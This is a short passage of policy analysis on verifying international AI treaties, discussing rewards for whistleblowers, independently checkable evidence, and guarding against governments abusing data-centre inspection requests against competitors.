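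A treaty might offer witnesses rewards to come forward, but this could also attract false accusations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests paying only when investigators can confirm the story independently. That is sensible in general, but if investigators can confirm the story only by entering the building, a state could prevent the payment by refusing inspection. The treaty could offer part of the reward for details that investigators can check elsewhere, such as a delivery date or a chip's serial number, and the rest if inspectors eventually get inside.

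A hostile government could also abuse the rule by requesting inspections of its competitors' busiest data centres. Even an honest operator might have to switch off a very large site while inspectors travelled to it. Requests should therefore need some evidence beyond high power use, and a government that repeatedly makes baseless requests should pay for the lost computing time. But if the threshold is too high, the inspectorate will have to prove most of its case before it can request an inspection.
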